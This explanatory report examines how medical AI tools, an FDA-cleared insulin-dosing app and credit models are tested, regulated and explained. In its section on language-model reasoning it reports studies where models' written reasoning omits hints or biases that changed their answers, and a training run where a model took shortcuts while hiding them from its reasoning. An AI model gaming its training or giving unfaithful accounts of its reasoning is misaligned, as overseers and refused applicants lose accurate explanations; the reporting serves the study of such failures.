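That can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14.1 points on accuracy. Vishwanath and colleagues had placed it last on the same benchmark. Comparing two answers side by side is different from awarding points for listed criteria, and OpenEvidence may also have improved in the nine months between the tests.

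### Counting severe errors in NOHARM

A doctor's preference for one answer does not show which answer is safer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; results updated July 2026) measured potential harm directly. The researchers built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from written requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice.

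Eight language models proposed 17,278 possible actions for the 100 cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. After the researchers merged duplicates, 4,249 remained. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the actions from 1 to 9, with three physicians rating each action. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that leaving it out could. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe.

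In one case, a patient with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues give Gemini's advice as an example of a weaker answer.

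A language model compared each answer with the list of rated actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. These are some of the severe-error rates, which Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, take from a chart in the paper:

| System | Type | Cases with a potentially severe error |
|---|---|---|
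| AMBOSS LiSA | Medical product with retrieval | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask | Medical product with retrieval | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence | Medical product with retrieval | 5.1% |
| Glass Health | Medical product with retrieval | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | 13.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medically trained model | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 15.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Medically trained model | 21.4% |
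| Llama 4 Maverick | General model | 24.6% |

All four medical products with retrieval did better than all 20 other models. Their scores also fell less when the researchers changed irrelevant details. But adapting a model to medicine is not enough. Google did this with its two MedGemma models, and they did no better than many general ones. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which medical models other than MedGemma 27B did not beat several general models. It notes that the models also differ in size and age, so the comparison does not show that medical training is useless. MedGemma 27B did about as well on NOHARM as some much larger general models.

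Instructions may explain part of the medical products' lead over general models. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for complete advice, the general models improved and the medical products got worse, probably because the companies had already tuned their products' instructions. The medical products still scored higher as a group than the four leading general models under every prompt. A hospital that uses a general model could close some of the gap by writing better instructions.

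The choice of products may also make the category look better than it is, since Wu and colleagues could run the full test only on systems whose makers gave them automated access. UpToDate Expert AI isn't among the four.

Doctors may get worse answers than the table suggests. When the researchers typed a subset of cases into the products by hand, the scores were lower than through automated access wherever they had both scores, though the tests took place at different times. The difference in access might also help explain why studies of OpenEvidence conflict, since Vishwanath and colleagues typed their questions into its website, while Feng and colleagues used automated access.

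Both AMBOSS and Doximity advertise that they came first in NOHARM. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the four products, so a buyer shouldn't choose among them by their NOHARM scores. OpenEvidence disputes Doximity's score, and its chief executive told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not allow re-tests. Several of the researchers have consulted for Google or Meta, which both make general models, so any resulting bias would more likely have hurt the medical products.

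### What potential harm says about patients

GPT-5.5's severe-error rate of 8.9% assumes that a doctor carries out the answer exactly as written and does nothing else, so it does not mean that the model would severely harm 8.9% of patients. In the expected-harm sum from the first section, NOHARM measures how often errors occur and how severe they could be, but not the chance that nobody catches them.

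That chance matters especially here because more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Suppose doctors ask GPT-5.5 about 1,000 similar cases and get 89 answers with a severe error, of which 71 leave out a necessary step and 18 recommend a dangerous one. If the doctors take three-quarters of the missing steps anyway and reject half of the dangerous recommendations, about 27 errors remain. If they instead assume the answers are complete, all 71 omissions remain. The grader also often counted a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

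Omissions are hard to catch because a citation supports only what the answer says. A doctor can check every source and still not notice that the answer never mentions a vital test. The mammogram readers who took the lack of a mark to mean that nothing was there made a similar mistake.

Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would carry potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than any model's advice. Doctors without AI would still treat their patients, so a more useful comparison is the team's randomised study, in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. Their plans scored higher when they could consult GPT-5.4 than when they could use only conventional resources. Even with GPT-5.4, their plans scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone, partly because the physicians left out good recommendations it had given them. The study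 scored written plans and involved no patients.

### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health has tested a general model, GPT-4o, on real visits through a tool called AI Consult, which runs in the background. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. When the clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the model the record so far and a summary of Kenyan guidelines. The model returns a green, yellow or red rating with a reason. A green rating needs no action, and the clinician can choose whether to open a yellow one. A red rating opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

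In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians looked for errors in the records. Korom and colleagues report these differences between clinicians with and without the tool:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 |
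| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one diagnostic error every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. The same calculation for treatment errors gives about 55% without the tool and 48% with it. The tool clearly reduced both kinds of error, but most of the errors remained.

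Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so the calls could easily have missed a real effect. The physicians also judged only what clinicians had written down, so a tool that prompts staff to fill gaps in the record could make care look better than it is. This seems most likely in history-taking, which showed the largest improvement.

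Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, co-wrote the study with Penda, so both had an interest in a good result.

### Safeguards for free-text answers

A hospital can't set a numerical threshold on a free-text answer, but AI Consult's three colours partly serve that purpose by sorting the output into categories, so an auditor can count how often a red was justified. Penda adjusted the threshold by rewording the prompt and adding examples. For instance, missing vital signs always had to trigger a red, while early versions gave too many reds for incomplete histories. During the study, the share of visits that began with a red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the errors.

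A second model can check an answer for missing steps. Wu and colleagues found that this worked better when the second model was different from the one that wrote the answer. The final reviewer also had to be a strong model, and some combinations made the advice worse. A hospital should also use the kind of deletion test described for sepsis to check whether the system flags questions that lack essential facts.

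US regulators rely mainly on doctors to check AI recommendations. Lazarus reports that in January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration gave decision-support tools more freedom, as long as doctors can independently check the tools' reasoning. Most of the dozen or more state laws passed in 2026 on AI in healthcare require a person to approve AI-assisted decisions before they reach a patient. These rules do more to prevent wrong recommendations than omissions.

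Having the clinician write a plan before the model checks it can protect better against omissions. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence for a plan starts from its answer and may never think of what is missing. With AI Consult, the model looks for gaps in the plan the clinician has already written. If it overlooks a missing test, the patient is usually no worse off than without the tool, unless the clinician has come to rely on a green rating.

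## Adjusting insulin doses through a conversation

Penda's AI Consult comments on decisions a clinician has just made. UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, works between visits, when no clinician is present. It asks patients about their blood sugar and symptoms and tells them how much insulin to take. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in December 2025. In June 2026 the company, also called UpDoc, announced it as the first cleared medical software that uses a language model to talk to patients.

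People starting insulin usually begin on a low dose, which a doctor or nurse raises in small steps until their blood sugar reaches its target. Too much insulin can cause confusion or unconsciousness within hours, while high blood sugar does its damage over years. The increases follow simple rules, but patients often have to wait for their next appointment to get one. Sharif Vakili, a Stanford doctor and UpDoc's chief executive, argues in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that patients should get each increase at home as soon as they need it.

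### From a spoken reading to a dose

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives the agency's account of the device. FDA (2025) also published its clearance letter, with a longer summary that UpDoc wrote. Neither explains how the conversation software works internally. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, infers how it works, partly from UpDoc's patents, which may not match the product.

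| Step | In the documents FDA published | Innolitics' inference |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor sets up the plan | Insulin type, starting and maximum dose, adjustment rule, blood sugar target, responses to symptoms | |
| The patient reports | By keypad, chat or voice; a connected meter can also send readings | A language model picks out the facts |
| The software records | Readings, doses taken, meals, presence or absence of symptoms | Fixed fields, which the patient may have to confirm |
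| Checks run | Limits on dose changes; a lock for certain symptoms | A check of the fields before they reach the calculator |
| The software computes the dose | In the cloud, from the doctor's settings | A separate "Clinical Service" does this with fixed rules |
| The patient gets the result | In the app, including by chat or voice | |

FDA's documents name a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service as the two parts of the cloud software. How they divide the work is Innolitics' interpretation, which is likely correct because FDA requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

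Unless the doctor chooses otherwise, the software limits each dose change to 20% up or down. It can raise the dose at most once every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can lower it daily. Repeated reductions trigger a review by the doctor or nurse. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the software may lock or change the dose. For any other symptom, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

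### A misheard reading

With this design, a language model has little opportunity to invent a dose, but it can give the calculator a wrong number. Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin a night. Her doctor's plan adds 2 units if her last three morning blood sugar readings average more than 130 milligrams per decilitre, and subtracts 4 units if any reading is below 70. The maximum dose is 40 units.

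Her last two readings were 120 and 125. This morning's is 65, which is too low, but the software records it as 165. The average should be about 103, and the low reading should cut her dose to 16 units. Instead the calculator finds

$$\frac{120 + 125 + 165}{3} \approx 137$$

and raises the dose to 22 units, 38% more than the plan calls for. The arithmetic is correct, and the new dose passes every limit. It is only 10% above the old one, because the 20% limit compares each dose with the previous dose and not with the dose she should be taking. If similar errors kept recurring, four increases of 20% would double her dose, though the maximum would stop it at 40 units.

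Different errors need different checks:

| Error | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|
| 65 becomes 1,650 | Rejecting readings outside a possible range |
| 65 becomes 165 | Reading the number back, or taking it directly from the meter |
| "I felt shaky" becomes "no symptoms" | Asking about symptoms separately and repeating the answer |
| A calculated dose of 16 is spoken as 60 | Comparing the number in the reply with the calculated dose |

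The third error is especially dangerous because shakiness is a common sign of low blood sugar. The symptom lock is one of UpDoc's strongest safeguards, but it works only if the conversation software records the symptom. In the last case, the patient could also check the app, which shows the current instructions in writing.

Innolitics's reconstruction includes confirmation by the patient, but the documents FDA published do not mention reading values back. A hospital can test for itself whether the app records spoken readings correctly, because each reading has one right answer, unlike a question about treatment. It could have people with different accents speak known readings to the app, some with a television on in the background, and count the mismatches.

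The test has to be large, though. If the software records *n* readings without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 correct readings, an error rate of 0.6% is still possible, which would mean about two wrong readings a year for someone who reports daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct readings. Most errors would not change the dose, so the hospital should include plenty of low readings, where a mistake matters most.

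The calculator is much easier to audit, because testers can compare every dose with the written rule.

### Clearance without a clinical trial

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison device was Hygieia's d-Nav, which also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes but takes readings from a keypad or meter. The FDA received the application on September 29, 2025 and cleared UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator 85 days later.

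According to the company's summary, "No clinical testing was performed." UpDoc submitted software and cybersecurity tests, and studies in which patients and clinicians performed the tasks that safety depends on. FDA concluded that people could use the device without making errors that would endanger patients, but its summary does not give the number of participants or any error rates.

Relying on d-Nav is reasonable for UpDoc's calculator, since both devices apply a dosing rule to the same kinds of data, but less so for the conversation, because d-Nav has no conversational feature. Evidence that UpDoc records speech correctly must therefore come from the software tests and user studies, and the public record does not show how well UpDoc performed in them.

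UpDoc's founders had earlier led a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice-based assistant for adjusting long-acting insulin. The trial followed 32 adults for eight weeks. Of the 16 who used the assistant, 13 reached their blood sugar target, compared with 4 of the 16 who had usual care. Half of the assistant's users reached their best dose within about 15 days, while at least half of the usual-care group had not reached theirs after eight weeks.

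The benefit was large for such a small trial, but the comparison was with usual care, so the gain may have come from adjusting doses every few days, which a keypad app could also do. The trial was also too small to settle how often readings are misheard. Sixteen people reporting daily for 56 days would supply about 900 readings, too few to rule out an error rate of 1 in 300. The trial probably did not test today's software either, because it ended in December 2022 and Innolitics dates UpDoc's first public claims about language models to January 2024. According to Digital Health Insights, the company was founded three months after the trial ended.

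### Whether FDA cleared a language model

UpDoc (2026) described the product in its June announcement as the first medical-device software "that uses patient-facing large language models". The clearance documents mention conversation by voice and chat but never a language model. A US health department spokesperson also appeared to contradict UpDoc, telling MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet that used generative AI, which produces text or images.

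The two statements might be compatible. FDA may classify UpDoc by its dose calculator and regard the conversation as a way of entering data, or the version it reviewed may have worked differently from the one now on sale. Innolitics suggested in June that the announcement might refer to a newer clearance not yet in the public database. But *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, links the announcement to the December decision. The record clearly shows that FDA accepted a dose calculator with a conversational front end, but not that it examined a language model and found it safe.

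UpDoc also describes its platform as doing more than the clearance covers. The platform is cleared to give insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes under a plan set by their clinician. The company's announcement also mentions arranging laboratory tests, coordinating with care teams and writing to the patient's record. Its early customers include Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. A hospital that buys the whole platform should ask UpDoc what evidence supports each function outside the clearance.

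### Changes that need no new application

A company normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can make some of these changes without a new clearance under a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. FDA approved such a plan along with UpDoc. The plan covers default settings and clinical definitions, new insulin products, extra dosing features such as adjustments for meals, the user interface, and new ways of entering data.

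Every change must preserve the deterministic dosing logic and the core clinical decisions. The updated software must pass all its automated tests. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. UpDoc could not use the plan to let a language model choose doses, and such a change would almost certainly need a new application.

These conditions protect the calculation better than its inputs. The plan lets UpDoc raise the highest dose a doctor can set and change which symptoms the software recognises, which affects when it locks. It also treats Spanish and Mandarin versions as interface improvements. FDA's description refers to written instructions and the app's interface, and may not cover spoken Spanish. If UpDoc adds spoken Spanish, a hospital should repeat its test of spoken readings in that language. The Spanish words for 60 (*sesenta*)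 and 70 (*setenta*) differ by one consonant, so the software could mishear a low reading of 60 as 70.

The hospital also needs to know when the language model changes. Innolitics cites press reports from 2024 that UpDoc used GPT-4 and models from Google, but the public FDA record does not identify a model or version. A supplier's update could change how the software handles a mumbled number even if the dosing code stays the same. The contract should require notice of such updates so the hospital can replay its recorded readings after each one.

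### FDA's proposal for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements and does not change policy. The paper's central idea is a grid with two axes: how independently a function acts, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

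Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis, independence. A function can only give information, as a heart-risk score does, direct someone to take an action, such as going to an emergency department, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second axis is risk, which can differ between functions with similar independence. For example, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

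Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high on the grid, even though it is only information, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower a function's rank. A device for patients may rank higher than one for doctors because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. FDA would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions.

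According to Innolitics' summary of the approach, the amount of evidence a device needs depends on its position on the grid, not on whether it uses a language model. A chatbot that suggests a cream for poison ivy would need less evidence than one that adjusts insulin, even if both used the same model. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require. FDA's discussion paper covers only generative AI, so it excludes a conventional calculator like d-Nav, no matter how dangerous a wrong dose would be.

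The grid does not measure how often a device is wrong. UpDoc and a chatbot that made up its own insulin doses could sit in much the same place on it, since both tell patients what to inject and a serious error by either could do equal harm. In the expected-harm sum, the consequences axis corresponds to severity, and the independence axis partly reflects the chance that nobody intervenes. The frequency of errors has to be measured by testing, where a deterministic calculator should have the advantage.

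### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

FDA has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the agency concedes that the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Gebru and Torres raise a similar objection to systems without a defined scope. FDA's answer is to test a device's competencies, much as examiners test doctors on some cases and infer how they will handle others.

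The first stage is benchmarking, which covers up to ten areas. Innolitics' account includes several that matter for a device like UpDoc:

- unit conversions and implausible values
- different accents and dialects
- repeated runs and reworded inputs
- attempts to push the device outside its intended use
- sending too many patients to emergency care as well as too few

The second stage checks performance in real or realistic clinical use. It could involve old patient data, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians reviewing real cases, or a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study. In both stages, FDA would test the finished device, not just the language model.

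The analogy with doctors is imperfect because language models can succeed on hard tasks and fail easy ones, whereas a person who can calculate a difficult dose can almost certainly tell 65 from 165. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that FDA test specific tasks under the intended conditions and avoid claims of general "competency". A hybrid system suits this approach because recording a reading and calculating a dose are separate tasks with separate error rates.

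The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if its maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, strongly favours the idea because premarket studies are expensive and test only one version. For insulin, though, monitoring may find a fault only after it has harmed someone. It would also miss misheard readings unless the company compared them with a recording or the patient's meter. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring are already looser than they should be.

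### Master files for the underlying models

Many device makers will build on another company's language model and know little about its training. FDA suggests that the model's developer could send the agency a confidential "master file". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file might describe the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures and the developer's commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application, and FDA's reviewers could read the file without showing it to the device maker.

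The file would not authorise the model for medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe. Hospitals would gain only indirectly, because they could not read the file either. Filing would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

Updates are harder to handle. Hall Render notes that makers may not be able to specify changes to a generative system far enough ahead for a change control plan. Although UpDoc could describe a new insulin product in 2025, it would have struggled to describe a language model its supplier had not yet built. The FDA suggests repeating the original benchmarks after a change and comparing the results.

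### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place similar devices differently. It also worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. It opposes treating every tool for patients as riskier by default, arguing that information for a future appointment is very different from an instruction to change a drug now. By that argument, UpDoc's insulin instructions would still rank as high risk.

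Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that doctors' and hospitals' groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, since developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. This seems right for the accuracy of the conversation software, which a clinic cannot fix. The clinic would still control the dosing plan and choose who reviews the alerts.

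FDA may also lack the legal power to do all of this. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new authority. Some lawyers question whether the agency has any power to regulate devices that perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took several years to issue the main guidance, but it was approving individual change control plans by 2020.

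## Deciding who gets credit

Lenders usually use a credit scorecard to estimate whether an applicant will repay. A scorecard is a narrow model that, like UpDoc's dose calculator, applies a fixed formula to a few recorded facts. A general model can read the same application, along with letters and bank statements that a scorecard can't use. In the United States, though, a lender that refuses someone has to give specific reasons, so it needs to know what produced the decision.

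### How a scorecard produces a score and its reasons

Most scorecards are logistic regressions, which lenders train on past loans using the facts they knew when each borrower applied. If *p* is the probability of default, the odds of repayment are (1 − *p*)/*p*. The model treats the logarithm of these odds as a weighted sum of the applicant's features *x*:

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

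Since each feature adds its own separate amount, the lender can convert the weights into whole-number points and fit the entire model on one page. On an invented scorecard, a score of 200 means odds of 20 to 1 that the applicant will repay, and every extra 20 points doubles the odds. The lender approves anyone with 200 or more. One applicant's file looks like this:

| Feature | Her value | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
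|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | 1 | 30 | 44 | 56 |
| Share of card limits used | 85% | 15 | 37 | 39 |
| Age of oldest account | 6 years | 40 | 38 | 42 |
| Credit applications in six months | 2 | 35 | 38 | 41 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 18% | 60 | 45 | 48 |
| Total | | 180 | 202 | 226 |

Her 180 points mean odds of 10 to 1 that she will repay, or a 9% chance of default. The lender's pass mark is set at a chance of about 5%, so the lender refuses her.

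To find the reasons, the lender looks for the features on which she lost the most points compared with other applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the US rules on refusals, accepts two comparison groups in its *Comment for 1002.9*: applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and all applicants. Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, she lost 22 points on card use and 14 on the late payment. Compared with all applicants, she lost 26 on the late payment and 24 on card use. Both comparisons give the same two reasons, but in opposite order. Even with a model that anyone can check by hand, the main reason for a refusal depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

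The scorecard would also let her work out how to pass. If using less than 30% of her card limits earns 50 points, paying down her cards would raise her score to 215. US rules don't require lenders to give this kind of advice. In a notice, they can list "length of residence" as a reason, for example, without adding that it was too short.

A scorecard is weakest on people unlike past borrowers. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its labelled cases leave out the people it refused. A recent immigrant may get few points for account age despite twenty years of paying bills abroad. A general model could use a letter about those years, but the scorecard has no field for it.

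### Shapley values for boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees, the method behind Epic's second sepsis model, can learn that heavy card use is more worrying in someone who has also paid late. How much each feature lowers an applicant's score then depends on the other features, so the lender can no longer read it from a table of points.

Shapley values offer a way to divide the blame. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group whose members contribute unequally. Applied to a credit model, the method starts from the average prediction and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order. For feature *i* out of *n*, the result is

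$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *S* runs over every set of the other features and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. Suppose an invented model uses two features:

| Known about the applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Heavy card use | 8% |
| Late payment | 7% |
| Both | 16% |

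If the method reveals card use first, card use adds 3 percentage points and the late payment adds 8. In the other order, the late payment adds 2 and card use adds 9. The averages are 6 points for card use and 5 for the late payment, which together account for the whole rise from 5% to 16%. With 20 features there are over a million sets to consider, but SHAP, the most popular software for this, has a version for trees that avoids evaluating each one separately.

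On a scorecard, the usual version of the method scores each feature as the applicant's points minus the comparison group's average, so it reproduces the CFPB's two methods exactly. The lender still has to make the same choice of comparison group.

Overlapping features can also distort the ranking of reasons for a low score. If an applicant's debts lowered her score by 12 points in total but the model holds four nearly identical measures of debt, each may get a Shapley value of only 3. A late payment that lowered her score by 5 points would then top the list. Lenders can avoid this by grouping related features before ranking them.

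The calculation also has to fill in the features it hasn't revealed. The usual approach borrows values from other people, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with a 25-year-old bank account. The model wasn't trained on such people, so its predictions for them may be meaningless. Another approach uses only realistic combinations, but it can attribute part of a refusal to a feature the model doesn't use, because that feature tends to occur with one it does use. A refusal notice based on this second approach could name something the lender never scored, which the CFPB does not allow.

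Rudin's objection that a second model may misdescribe the first has less force here, since Shapley values always add up to the actual prediction. But very different calculations can produce the same total, and the values don't tell applicants which change would get them approved. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) from FinRegLab, a US research group on financial technology, recommends validating an explanation technique in the setting where the lender will use it. One way is to build a test model whose true reasons are known and check that the technique recovers them. A lender should also check that the trees predict defaults noticeably better than a scorecard, since a scorecard doesn't need a separate explanation technique or this validation.

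### Reasons written by a language model

A general model can refuse the same applicant in a letter that mentions her card use and late payment. The letter may be easier to understand than a list of features, but it may not describe the calculation behind the refusal. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision, and an unfaithful explanation can still sound reasonable.

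In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

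Newer models still have this problem. In October 2026, Google described an accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so its reasoning looked better than its behaviour. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

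Lenders could create similar pressure without meaning to. Suppose a developer trains a model on feedback from reviewers who reject any refusal letter that mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. The model might learn to ignore neighbourhoods in its decisions, or it might only learn to leave them out of the letters. Google's experiment did not involve loans, so its percentages don't indicate how often this would happen.

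Two other studies looked at loans directly. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, published in October 2025, AlMarri and colleagues asked general models to predict defaults and explain which features mattered. They used SHAP to estimate which features had influenced the predictions, and the models' own explanations often differed from those estimates. Given the limits of SHAP described above, a mismatch doesn't prove that the model's explanation was wrong, but a lender could not safely put that explanation in a refusal notice without checking it.

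*Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues in early 2026, tested models more directly on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. Their software changed one detail of an application and looked for changes that shifted a model's decisions but were not given as a justification in its written reasoning. Across six models, it found effects of gender, race and factors the researchers had not specified in advance, such as how formally the applicant wrote.

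A lender can run a similar test on its own letters. If 400 refusal letters give card use as the reason, the lender can rerun those files through the model many times with the original card use and with a much lower figure. A rise in approvals from 5% to 60% would support the letters, while a rise from 5% to 8% would suggest that most of them are wrong. Comparing approval rates is better than looking for a reversed decision, because a real reason may not be enough on its own to change the outcome. The applicant above might gain 15 points by cutting her card use to 60%, but she would still fail with 195.

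This test shows whether reasons are right on average, but each refused applicant is entitled to an accurate reason. A simpler solution is a hybrid system in which a scorecard determines the decision and the reasons for it, and the general model only puts those reasons into plain language. Software or a clerk can then check that the letter contains the scorecard's reasons and no others.

### How language models perform on loan applications

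AlMarri and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the general models with that of LightGBM, a program that builds boosted trees. They concluded that general models used zero-shot were too limited to predict default from structured data on their own. This matches the results from hospital records, where narrow models with plenty of local examples usually did better on structured data. General models have improved since 2025, so a lender would need to repeat the comparison, preferably on recent loans whose outcomes it already knows.

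Free text is a more promising use. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo's *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to turn the loan descriptions that borrowers wrote for the lending website Lending Club into risk scores. Adding this score as a feature improved a boosted-tree model's predictions. But if the score causes a refusal, the lender still has to find out what in the description led to it, since "your loan description" would hardly count as a specific reason.

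The wording of a request can change a general model's decision even when the facts stay the same. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, August 2025) tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, with the same table rows converted into text in several ways. One format might list "income: 2,000", while another puts the income in a full sentence. The format significantly affected both how well the models performed and how equally they treated different groups. Some formats that gave better predictions also widened the gaps between groups. Adding example cases improved performance by 4.9% to 59.6%, but widened the gaps on some datasets and narrowed them on others.

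With a general model, two applicants with identical finances could get different answers because someone made a minor edit to the prompt between their applications. A scorecard avoids this problem because it receives numbers in fixed fields.

The best-known evidence on racial bias is now mainly of historical interest. For the 2024 paper *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues took real US mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. With GPT-4 Turbo, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The gaps were largest for riskier loans. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions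 eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap.

Bowen and colleagues also found that the models' recommendations closely tracked real lenders' decisions. This agreement doesn't show that the models can predict who will repay, and a model can reproduce past lenders' prejudices along with their judgement.

Later work suggests the instruction may not work reliably. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, a 2025 study of hiring, found that similar instructions stopped working when the prompt included realistic details such as a company's description of its culture. The gaps in interview rates reached 12%, and they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The task was different, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume which groups a general model will favour. A lender would have to test the exact prompt it uses,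 including any text that seems irrelevant.

Such a test is simple for explicit race. A lender can send the model two files that differ only in the applicant's race or in a name that suggests it. A scorecard that uses neither names nor race passes automatically, but its other inputs can still disadvantage one group more than another. More flexible narrow models don't necessarily help. *Predictably Unequal?*, by Fuster and colleagues in 2022, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain when mortgage lenders replaced logistic regression with machine learning. A lender therefore also needs to compare approval and default rates between groups, whichever model it uses.

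### The US duty to explain a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete consumer application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them.

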